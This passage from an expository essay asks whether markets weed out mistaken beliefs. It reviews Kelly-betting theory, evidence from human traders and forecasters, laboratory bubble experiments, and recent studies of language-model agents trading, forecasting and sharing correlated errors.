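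In Norman's example, one trader always puts the probability of event A at 60 per cent and the other always puts it at 40 per cent. The true probability is 60 per cent if the market's wealth-weighted forecast is at least 50 per cent, and 40 per cent otherwise, so the richer trader is always right. If they start with equal wealth and the first outcome is A, the trader who believes 60 per cent then owns three fifths of the wealth, and her chance of eventually owning nearly all of it is about 73 per cent. Once she is 7.6 times as rich as her rival, that chance is about 95 per cent. The price ends up accurate whichever trader wins, but the winner's belief is correct only because she became rich.

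Norman applies the idea to inflation. A policymaker's goal is 2 per cent, but each period she sets a target halfway between this goal and the target the market expects. If the market expects 6 per cent, she sets 4. Each trader is almost certain of one figure, so nearly all the wealth moves to those who predicted 4. The market then expects 4, so the next target is 3, and the one after that is 2.5. The market's forecast approaches 2 per cent as long as the policymaker gives her own goal some weight.

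Norman argues that the same process would lead an economy out of a liquidity trap, where low expected inflation and interest rates near zero sustain each other. This argument is less convincing because his traders bet on the policymaker's target, not on inflation itself. The trap therefore has no effect on which traders gain wealth, and the proof is identical to the one for an economy without a trap.

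In Norman's examples, at least one forecast is correct once the market adopts it, but for some events no such forecast exists. Suppose the two traders bet on whether a road will be clear, and drivers crowd onto it when the market forecasts that it will be clear. The chance of a clear road is 40 per cent if the market's forecast is at least 50 per cent, and 60 per cent otherwise. The poorer trader is always right, so wealth keeps moving back towards an even split and both traders survive. The price is always at least 10 points from the true probability. A better-informed trader could not correct it, because any forecast would become wrong once it set the price.

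## Evidence from human traders and forecasters

If markets remove mistaken beliefs, the people who hold them should lose wealth, leave the market or stop affecting prices. Most studies of human traders measure only one of these outcomes, and the results often differ between outcomes.

### Do people with mistaken beliefs save more?

In theory, a mistaken trader can outlast an accurate one by saving more, as the optimistic farmer did. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested whether people with mistaken beliefs do this. Participants divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on a hard reasoning task related to the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The other closed door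 then has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize, but most people say one half.

This error is large by the standards of earlier sections. In a market of Kelly bettors, the wealth of someone who put the probability at one half would fall to a hundredth of an accurate rival's in about 81 bets. If her rival saved 90 per cent of his wealth each period, she would have to save about 95 per cent of hers to keep up.

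Most participants in Kendall and Oprea's main treatment had severely biased beliefs and consumed too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the best amount. The second premise, that agents save alike, therefore failed, and this helped selection because the mistaken participants saved less. The result is good evidence about errors of reasoning, since someone who misjudges a hard problem may well misjudge how much to save too. It is weaker evidence about errors such as excessive optimism, which could affect people who reason well.

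People can also correct such an error before they lose much. *Financial Engineering and Rationality* describes an experiment with an asset based on the Monty Hall problem. By the end, most participants understood the problem, and their average valuation was very close to the true expected value.

### Losing traders in Taiwan

Some of the best field evidence comes from complete trading records of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean analyzed in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009). Between 1995 and 1999, trading reduced the returns of individual investors as a group by 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points.

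Wealth therefore moved in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but about two thirds of what individuals lost went to brokers and the state as commissions and transaction taxes, not to traders with better forecasts. The transfer was also slow. An investor who loses 3.8 percentage points a year takes about 18 years to fall to half the wealth she would have had without trading, and she can make up the loss from her salary.

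In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), the same economists used data from 1992 to 2006 to rank Taiwanese day traders, who buy and sell a share on the same day, by their returns in one year and then measured their returns in the next. The top 500 earned about 0.38 per cent a day after fees in the following year, and the lowest-ranked traders lost about 0.29 per cent a day. Someone who lost that share of her whole wealth every trading day would lose about half of it in a year. Fewer than 1 per cent of day traders could reliably make a profit after fees.

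A 2020 follow-up, *Learning, Fast or Slow*, found that unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones. But many kept trading despite long experience of losses, and day traders as a group still lost money. Without newcomers, selective quitting should gradually leave a more profitable group. The continuing losses suggest that persistent losers and new arrivals offset this effect. These studies measure profits and exit, so they do not show whether share prices became more accurate.

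### Who sets the price

A market may limit the effect of mistaken traders without making them poor. On the Iowa Electronic Market, a trader could always pay the exchange a dollar for a bundle of one contract on each candidate, which together paid exactly a dollar. This made some mistakes easy to identify. Suppose there were two candidates, and a trader paid 60 cents for a contract on the first when other traders were offering 45 cents for the second. She could have bought the bundle and sold the second contract, getting the first for 55 cents.

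In *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004), Kenneth Oliven and Thomas Rietz counted such mistakes in the 1992 presidential market. Traders who accepted existing offers made them far more often than traders who posted the offers. An earlier study of the 1988 market, *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, found that many traders were biased towards the candidate they supported. Traders who posted offers close to the market price showed much less of this bias, and the market forecast the result better than the polls did.

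These prices were accurate because the traders who chose to set them made fewer errors than the others. Selection by wealth probably contributed little, since the market limited each person's investment to 500 dollars.

Such sorting works only if people know when they are likely to be wrong. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2022), in *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate*, ran betting markets, auctions and committees with 15 classic tasks that tend to produce errors. Letting people choose how strongly to take part greatly reduced some errors in the group's results and had no effect on others. Much of the difference arose because in some tasks people who did better were also much more confident, and so had more influence, while in others confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

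Decades of competition have not stopped racetrack bettors from staking too much on horses that are unlikely to win, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers measured it in American races from 1992 to 2001 in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010). People who bet on horses with odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 per cent of their stakes on average, while those who always backed the favourite lost about 5.5 per cent.

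An accurate bettor would avoid long shots, but she couldn't make money by backing every favourite, because the track takes a share of all bets. People who understand the bias therefore have little reason to place the bets that would correct it.

Current prediction markets show a similar pattern. In *Makers and Takers*, a 2025 working paper, Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Buyers of very cheap contracts lost most of their money, while expensive contracts earned small profits. Traders who accepted posted offers also did worse than those who posted them. Prices were still informative and became more accurate as the event approached.

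### A market where forecasts set the price

Forecasts of a share price can change the price, whereas bets on a horse do not change which horse wins. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, studied this in a laboratory market with six participants and 50 periods. Each participant advised a pension fund only by forecasting the price of a risky asset, and a computer did the trading.

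The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period, and money in the bank earned 5 per cent. Its fundamental value, the present value of all its future dividends, was therefore 3/0.05, or 60. The computer set the price by the formula

price now = (average forecast of next period's price + 3) / 1.05.

Participants did not know this formula. They knew the dividend, the interest rate and that higher forecasts increased their fund's demand, so they had enough information to work out the value of 60. They could not communicate or see each other's forecasts. They had to forecast the next period's price before learning the current one, so the latest price they knew was from two periods before the one they were predicting.

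Pay depended on accuracy. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, one that was off by 3.5 earned 975, and one that was off by 7 or more earned nothing. The computer rejected forecasts above 1,000, but participants learned about this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

Under these rules, forecasters who share an error lose little of their earnings. The asset is worth 60, but if everyone forecasts 100 in every period, the price is 98.1 and everyone still earns 93 per cent of the maximum. The formula does pull the price back towards 60. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which reruns this market with language models, argues that this pull makes a bubble quite hard to create.

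Bubbles still formed in five of the six groups in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2016). Prices rose to as much as fifteen times the asset's value and first peaked between periods 22 and 38. In the largest bubbles, the price stopped rising only when forecasts reached the hidden limit, and then it crashed. Averaged over all groups and periods, the gap between the price and the asset's value of 60 was 2.6 times that value. Even in the group without a clear bubble, the price differed from the asset's value by an average of 98 per cent.

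Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32 people to check whether a few unusual participants had caused the bubbles. Large bubbles formed in six of seven groups, and in five of those the first one peaked within 16 periods. Averaging more forecasts did not help because the errors were similar. In the groups with large bubbles, between 56 and 69 per cent of the average squared error came from the gap between the group's average forecast and the price. The seventh premise, that agents' errors differ, largely failed even though participants could not see each other's forecasts, but they had all seen the same rising prices.

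Trading for profit does not necessarily make people behave more sensibly. Bao and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose their own trades and earned the profits, and bubbles formed even more easily. They also cite an experiment in which high forecasts lowered the price instead of raising it, as when farmers expect a high price and grow too much. In that experiment, prices quickly settled at 60. When high forecasts lower the price, people who share an error see evidence against it, but in the asset market they see evidence that seems to support it.

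### Why an accurate forecaster has to predict the bubble

Suppose five participants forecast 400 for the next period and the sixth forecasts 60. By the formula, the current price is about 330. If the others still expect prices near 400 one period later, the sixth participant's forecast will be about 270 too low. She knows what the asset is worth, but she earns nothing because her task is to forecast its price. That price depends on what the others will expect a period later, so she needs to predict their forecasts.

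In the only one of Bao and colleagues' large groups without a large bubble, a participant worked out that the value was 60 and forecast it in the first two periods. The price came in lower, so she gave up on 60, kept her forecasts close to the last price and later began to follow trends. Another participant tried to fight a bubble by forecasting zero, but in her group of 24, a forecast of zero instead of 900 would have lowered the price by only about 36.

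A bubble can even be consistent with perfect forecasts. If the gap between the price and 60 grows by exactly 5 per cent each period and everyone expects this, everyone is right every time. Economists call this a rational bubble. The bubbles in the 2008 experiment grew much faster. In the five groups that had one, the gap's average growth rate ranged from 25 to 105 per cent a period, and was about 35 per cent in three of them.

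Participants underestimated the bubble while they were creating it. Under the pricing formula, the average forecast for the next period is always 1.05 times the current price, minus 3. At a price of 360, for example, the average forecast was 375. If the gap between the price and the fundamental value of 60 then grew by 36 per cent, the next price was 468, and the average forecast was too low by 93. To earn anything, a participant would have had to forecast a much higher price than the others did, which would have pushed the price up further.

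Almost all participants earned far less than the possible 25 euros. Average earnings were between 0.77 and 2.14 euros in the six large groups with large bubbles, and 7.75 euros in the stable group.

The experiment did not test selection by wealth, because every forecast had the same weight regardless of the participant's past accuracy. But weighting participants by their records would not have removed the bubble, since anyone who forecast 60 during the bubble had one of the worst records.

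An earlier version of the experiment, in 2005, used an asset with a value of 60 and gave some weight to robot traders that always forecast 60. *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) describes the results. The robots' weight rose as the price moved away from 60, though it never exceeded 25 per cent, and forecasts could not go above 100. In two of the seven groups the price moved slowly towards 60, in two it kept swinging around 60, and in two it had large swings that died down. In the seventh, the price suddenly dropped, apparently because a participant who had been forecasting about 55 typed 5.25. The robots helped because their weight did not depend on how accurate their past forecasts had been. An investor who tried to do the same with her own money could run out before the price came down.

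### Dropping rules instead of going broke

People can also abandon a way of forecasting that has done badly, while keeping their money. William Brock and Cars Hommes modelled this in 1997. In their model, people choose among several forecasting rules, and the share who choose rule h is

nₕ = exp(β × Uₕ) / (exp(β × U₁) + exp(β × U₂) + …).

Uₕ measures how well the rule has performed, and β measures how strongly people respond to differences in performance. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they all choose the best-performing rule.

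Anufriev and Hommes add memory and inertia. In each period, a rule's performance becomes

Uₕ = −(latest error)² + η × (previous Uₕ),

where η, between zero and one, says how much past errors count. A fraction δ of people keep their old rule, and only the rest choose again by the Brock-Hommes formula. For most of their simulations, Anufriev and Hommes set β to 0.4, η to 0.7 and δ to 0.9.

Suppose half the participants use one rule and half use another, and that in the first period the first rule is wrong by 1 and the second by 2. Their scores are −1 and −4, so about 77 per cent of those who choose again pick the first rule. Only a tenth of participants choose again, so the first rule's share rises from 50 to just under 53 per cent.

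The formula is closely related to the one for wealth among Kelly bettors. If a rule's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to past events, β is 1 and nobody has any inertia, the shares equal the wealth shares of Kelly bettors who started out equally rich. A Kelly bettor's losses permanently reduce her wealth, but with η at 0.7, an error from ten periods ago has less than 3 per cent of its original weight, so a rule that has lost most of its followers can quickly regain them. If one rule's squared error is always larger than another's by 1, its share settles at about 21 per cent instead of falling to zero.

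Anufriev and Hommes used four rules that resemble what participants did:

| Rule | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 65 per cent of the last price plus 35 per cent of the previous forecast |
| Weak trend | Last price plus 0.4 times the last change |
| Strong trend | Last price plus 1.3 times the last change |
| Anchor | Halfway between the last price and the average past price, plus the last change |

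The most accurate rule depends on which rule most people use. If everyone follows the strong trend rule and the first two prices are 70 and 80, the price reaches about 146 in the seventh period. For that period, the trend rule's forecast is 135, the adaptive rule's is about 111, and a forecast based on the asset's true value is 60. None of these forecasts earns any points, but the trend rule has by far the smallest error, so people who switch rules will switch to it. If most people use the adaptive rule instead, the price moves smoothly towards 60 and the adaptive rule is the most accurate.

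In one of the 2008 groups, the strong trend rule's modelled share was more than 90 per cent after 25 periods of rising prices. When forecasts reached the limit of 1,000, the trend broke and the rule's share fell quickly. The anchor rule took over because it was better at predicting turning points. Selection favoured the rule that best predicted prices throughout, but the rules themselves were creating those prices.

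Anufriev and Hommes compared the model with data from 20 groups. With β, η and δ fitted separately to each group, the model predicted the next price better than any single rule in 19 of them. A forecast of 60 was by far the worst predictor. The comparison gives the model an advantage, because it has three adjustable numbers and because the rules came from the behaviour of participants in some of the same groups. The model also starts afresh each period from the actual past prices.

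A harder test was to fit the model to the first 43 periods and predict the last six or seven. On average, the model did better than a standard statistical model that predicts each price from the previous two. When prices kept swinging, its predictions could get out of step with them, causing large errors. The data support the idea that people switch between simple rules more strongly than they support the exact formula. The model also can't show whether people would have learned to forecast 60, because that is not one of its four rules.

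Giving people less time to think can make prices more accurate. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, found that participants under high time pressure used simpler adaptive forecasts, and prices stayed closer to the asset's value. With more time, they extrapolated trends and created bubbles.

Real markets might do better than these experiments because their traders have already survived competition, while laboratory participants have not. *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets* (Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova, 2014) points out that earlier experiments ignored this difference. But survivors may be good at profiting from a bubble instead of correcting it. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that hedge fund managers bought technology stocks during the bubble of the late 1990s and sold them before the crash, which made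 prices less accurate while the bubble lasted.

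## Language models as traders and forecasters

A market corrects a mistaken trader only if she loses money and the loss reduces her effect on prices. Experiments with language models often include only the first condition. Many give every agent the same influence in each period, and others let agents trade at prices they are too small to affect.

### Bubbles among language models

Saxena and colleagues reran the 2008 forecasting market with 15 language models in place of people. For 50 periods, six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60, under the original pricing and pay rules and with almost the same instructions. Each agent saw past prices and its own past forecasts, and wrote a justification before each new forecast.

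In the first set of markets, all six agents used the same model. Saxena and colleagues ran each model 6 to 20 times and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five models produced bubbles. The table compares them with the human groups of 2008, with prices calculated from the reported overpricing.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Periods from start of bubble to peak |
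| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 |
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 |
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 |

Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time. The other seven, mostly small or older models, produced no bubbles, but at least 79 per cent of each model's agents made systematically biased forecasts. With GPT-4o Mini, for example, the average price was 76.

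Models of moderate ability produced most of the bubbles. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a weak model cannot extrapolate a trend well enough to create a bubble, while a strong one works out that the asset is worth 60. When they turned off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared, much as time pressure reduced bubbles among people.

As in the human experiment, agents earn points for accurate forecasts, but the market does not select for accuracy, because each forecast counts for one sixth of the price regardless of what the agent has earned. An agent that earns nothing for 49 periods affects the last price as much as the most successful agent does.

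### How strong models joined the bubbles

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always formed bubbles on their own, while R1-Llama, Gemma, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Over 50 runs that differed only in their random numbers, the results varied widely:

- In 30 per cent of runs, a bubble formed and most of the price swings came in the first half.
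- In 12 per cent, a bubble formed after a fairly calm first half.
- In 10 per cent, a bubble formed and large swings continued throughout.
- In 18 per cent, the price was unstable but no bubble formed.
- In 30 per cent, the price stayed calm, usually at or close to 60.

Just over half the runs had a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had both kept forecasting 60, the price would have stayed below 660 under the pricing formula, even with every other forecast at the maximum of 1,000. Prices went well above that, so the strong models must have changed their forecasts.

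Saxena and colleagues placed one strong model among five Qwen3-14B agents. Every run of this market produced a bubble. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, but started to follow the trend after this earned them few points. Only Gemini 3 Flash benefited from the change. It earned an average of 536 points a period out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen agents in its market earned 388. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than the 406 earned by the Qwen agents in its market.

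The justifications suggest a reason for the difference. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to base its forecasts on what it expected the other participants to forecast. GPT-5 Mini for a time mixed the trend with its estimate of the asset's value, which kept its forecasts too low while the price was rising. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes mentioned the pricing formula, which was not in its instructions, so it had probably learned about the published experiment in training.

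In Saxena and colleagues' market, the experimenter pays each participant for its own accuracy, so no money passes between participants. They describe Gemini 3 Flash as exploiting the weaker agents, but the Qwen agents earned only about 4 per cent less alongside it than alongside GPT-5 Mini.

Gemini 3 Flash, the more successful model, made the market less stable. When it was present, bubbles peaked after 6.1 periods, and the price fell by half over the next 5.9. With six Qwen agents, bubbles peaked after 6.6 periods and the price took another 8.6 to halve. With GPT-5 Mini, the rise and the fall each took about 9.2 periods.

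Selection by earnings would therefore have favoured the wrong agent. If the formula had weighted each forecast by average earnings, and earnings had stayed the same, Gemini 3 Flash's weight would have risen from 16.7 to 21.6 per cent. The weight of GPT-5 Mini, whose caution slowed the bubbles, would have fallen to 13.6 per cent.

Later experiments have used newer models than GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but in other kinds of market, so they do not show whether newer models would keep the price at 60 in a market with a mix of traders.

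### Buying and selling in a double auction

Stock exchanges usually work as double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade happens when someone accepts one. In 1962 Vernon Smith showed that people trading this way quickly reach the price that economic theory predicts, although none of them knows that price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated his experiment with GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

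Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all using the same model. Every buyer had a private maximum it should pay, and every seller had a private minimum it should accept. On each side, these limits ran from 75 cents to 3.25 dollars in steps of 25 cents. At a price of 2 dollars, six buyers and six sellers can trade without a loss, and if they all do, the group gains 7.50 dollars in total.

Struski and colleagues ran ten markets for each model. Each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, a randomly chosen agent could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best one from the other side. The table gives average results for the fifth round and the change in the spread of prices since the first. The spread measures how far prices typically were from 2 dollars, as a percentage of 2 dollars.

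| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Share of possible gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6 | 11.7 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 72% |
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8 | 3.5 | not given |

All three models did worse than people, and only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily. GPT-5.4 traded least because its agents improved their offers one cent at a time and rarely accepted one before the two sides met. If the best buyer offers $1 and the best seller asks for $3, closing the gap this way takes about 200 of the round's 300 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents accepted offers sooner, on average when the two sides were about 50 cents apart.

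Struski and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might have completed more trades in longer rounds, but they argue that a market is inefficient for as long as it takes to find the right price. They do not conclude that small models trade better in general, since they tested only one small model and did not design the experiment to compare sizes.

Losing has no lasting effect in this market either. In each round, every agent gets a new unit to buy or sell and the same chance to post offers, even if it has missed every profitable trade. Prices can therefore improve only if agents change how they trade. The agents also know exactly what a unit is worth to them, and their mistakes were in bargaining. A model can thus make a market less efficient without any mistaken belief about value.

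### Trading with real money

Agents that trade from their own accounts do become less important when they lose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models 10,000 dollars each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and made new decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human help. All six lost money:

| Model | Trades | Return over 57 days |
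| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% |

A model could put no more than 15 per cent of its account into any one market, so as Grok 4.1 Fast lost money, its largest possible stake fell from 1,500 dollars to about 1,040. At the models' average rate of loss, a model would lose half its money in about five months, compared with about 18 years for the Taiwanese individual investors at their own rate.

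The models' shrinking accounts cannot have made Kalshi's prices more accurate, because even at the start they were too small to affect prices noticeably, according to Zhang and colleagues. Outside an experiment, a model's owner can also replace the money it loses, which keeps its influence from falling.

The order of the six models is not a reliable ranking of their skill. On 6 February, Grok 4.20 was 15.5 per cent ahead, and it was still the best of the six a week later. By 9 March it had lost a fifth of its starting money and GLM-4.7 had overtaken it.

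The same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, another prediction market, for the last four weeks of the period, and lost only 1.1 per cent on average. They could choose among all of Polymarket's markets, while on Kalshi they had a fixed list. They also traded much less, and Grok 4.1 Fast did not trade at all, so the smaller losses do not show that they forecast better. The share of bets a model wins does not show how well it forecasts either. GLM-4.7 won only about one in ten of its settled bets on Polymarket but lost almost nothing, which is possible because a contract that costs 10 cents breaks even if it pays out one time in ten.

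Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models for three days with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2 per cent from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly broke even and GLM-5 lost 4.1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades there but gained 6.0 per cent on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1 per cent. Simulated orders always went through, but the exchanges often rejected real ones because nobody would take the other side. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that three days is too short a period to draw conclusions from.

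A model's general ability poorly predicts how well it trades. In live tests on US stocks and Polymarket, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that the models people rated highest as chatbots were not the best traders.

An agent that loses money could also change its strategy. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, had 32 agents trade five American shares at the actual prices of 2024, so the agents' losses could not affect prices. Every ten trading days, each agent chose whether to base its trades on company accounts or on price trends. Half had instructions to pay attention to which style was earning more. The instruction clearly moved agents towards the more profitable style when they used GPT-4o-mini, but not when they used DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen models. The test was small and used older models. It also measured the effect of the instruction, so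 agents using the other three models may have switched about as often without it.

### Forecasts compared with market prices

A model can forecast quite well and still lose money to a market that forecasts slightly better. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and a contract on it costs 67 cents. A small trader who knows the true chance and bets by the Kelly rule needs about 335 such bets to double her money. A trader who uses the same rule but believes the chance is 80 per cent loses half her money in about 27 bets. Even the accurate trader might gain nothing after costs, since Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices in prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents.

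Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that put an event's probability at 55 and 95 per cent. Both predict that the event will happen, but with different confidence. If the true chance is 70 per cent, the first has an expected score of 0.2325 and the second 0.2725, while a forecast of 70 per cent would have an expected score of 0.21.

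The best language models of 2024 forecast less accurately than the best human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events on which lower scores are better. The top model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could also see a crowd's forecast. The general public scored about 0.12, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, scored about 0.10.

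The top model scored better when it was given the crowd's forecast, but this kind of improvement may add nothing to a market. A model that repeats the market price matches the market's score without adding any information.

A more recent test used the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, whose results the models could not have seen in training. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four models made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market. They differed sharply in calibration (whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time), in the honesty of their self-assessments and in how sensibly they bet. Two models with similar forecasts may therefore lose money at different rates, and selection between them would favour the more careful bettor.

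Comparing a model's forecasts with market prices is fair only if the model and the traders could have had the same information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares 15 models with prices on 208 questions from Manifold, an online prediction market. The final price reflects news up to the moment a question is settled, while a model without web access has no information from after its training cutoff. The study therefore also uses the last price before each model's cutoff. This can favour the model, because if nobody had bet by then, the study uses the question's starting price, which is 50 per cent unless the question's creator chose another. A model that beats the starting price may not have beaten any human forecast.

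### Experiments in which losses compound

Language models have also traded in a market much like the Kelly bettors' market, where gains and losses carry over and the richest agents affect prices most. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) set up a betting pool for three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8. In each round, three fair coin tosses produced one of eight outcomes. The agents divided their wealth among the outcomes, and those who had bet on the correct one shared all of the pool in proportion to their bets on it.

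The three agents each received a report about the same coin and knew how reliable their own report was. The first agent's report was always right, the second's was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the third's was wrong 25 per cent of the time. After 40 rounds, the first agent had at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five runs, and the pool's odds had moved to match that agent's beliefs.

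This is close to what the theory predicts. If all the agents had followed the Kelly rule, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's would have grown by an average of 0.325 a round. Over 40 rounds, that would make the first agent about 440,000 times as rich as the second.

Selection was this fast because the agents differed so greatly. Qian's experiment also tests selection for better information rather than better beliefs. All three agents used the same model, and the second and third could have been entirely correct about what their unreliable reports implied. The result shows that language models can bet on a simple puzzle well enough for better-informed agents to gain wealth, but not that a market would remove a model with a lasting bias.

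In a second market, luck affected the results. Two agents always received the same report, so they should have ended up equally rich. They did in two of the four runs that Qian could score, but in the other two, one agent finished far ahead. Qian attributes this to agents sometimes betting everything on one outcome. If one guessed differently from the other and was wrong, it lost all its money and could never recover. Knowing one coin leaves four possible outcomes, so an agent that put a quarter of its wealth on each would never have gone broke.

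The format of agents' answers can determine which agents gain wealth. In Qian's first attempt at these markets, the program could read only 36 per cent of the agents' replies, because many agents reached the length limit before stating a bet. The program spread the missing bets evenly over the outcomes, and these default bets largely determined how wealth moved. Qian corrected the problem and ran the markets again.

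Other experiments remove agents that run out of money. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no information about how they earned or lost money and no memory of earlier rounds.

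In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In another version, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. At first an agent wrote about 309 tokens per answer, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round. By the end the average was 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 10 per cent because the surviving agents no longer worked through the problems.

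Both markets selected strongly, but only the first selected for accuracy. Some of its improvement may not have come from selection, since accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent when Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random. This was possibly because rewording tended to make the instructions more detailed, but with only ten runs, the rise could also have been chance.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses bankruptcy to build a team of agents for harder tasks. Agents bid for the right to take the next step, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous one. An agent profits if its work makes the next step valuable to others. Each agent's bid never changes, so getting richer does not help it win more often. The system removes agents with negative wealth, while rich agents produce modified copies of themselves.

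With agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the team's score on a mathematics test rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in its best run. Its average was 43.9 per cent, lower than the 51.9 per cent the same model scores working alone. The system selects for useful actions, and none of its prices represents a forecast.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) combines compounding with a price that does represent beliefs. Ten agents, all using Llama 3.1 8B, started with 100 dollars each and kept their gains and losses through 50 questions about common misconceptions. Each agent bet a larger share of its money when its confidence was further above the price, so agents that had done well could move the price more. The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent.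 The difference is within the margin of error, but there was no sign that selection improved the market's accuracy, as it should. The agents tended to be wrong about the same questions, so shifting money between them could correct few errors.

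## Errors that AI agents share, and what weighting agents by their record can do

Selection depends on the seventh premise, that agents' errors differ, because wealth moves only between traders who disagree. One agent that disagrees with the rest can be enough. Suppose event A has a true probability of 0.7, and nine of ten equally wealthy agents believe it is 0.6. If the tenth believes it is 0.7, that agent will own half the wealth after about 102 periods if wealth shifts at its average rate.

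Averaging works only if the agents' errors cancel out. Selection can work even when they don't, as long as one agent is consistently closer to the truth than the rest. A group of language models may have errors that don't cancel out and no member that is consistently more accurate than the others.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Two models from different companies,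 with no announced connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the other factors. The questions may explain some of this. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so more accurate models may choose those answers more often. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models' errors look similar, because the models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

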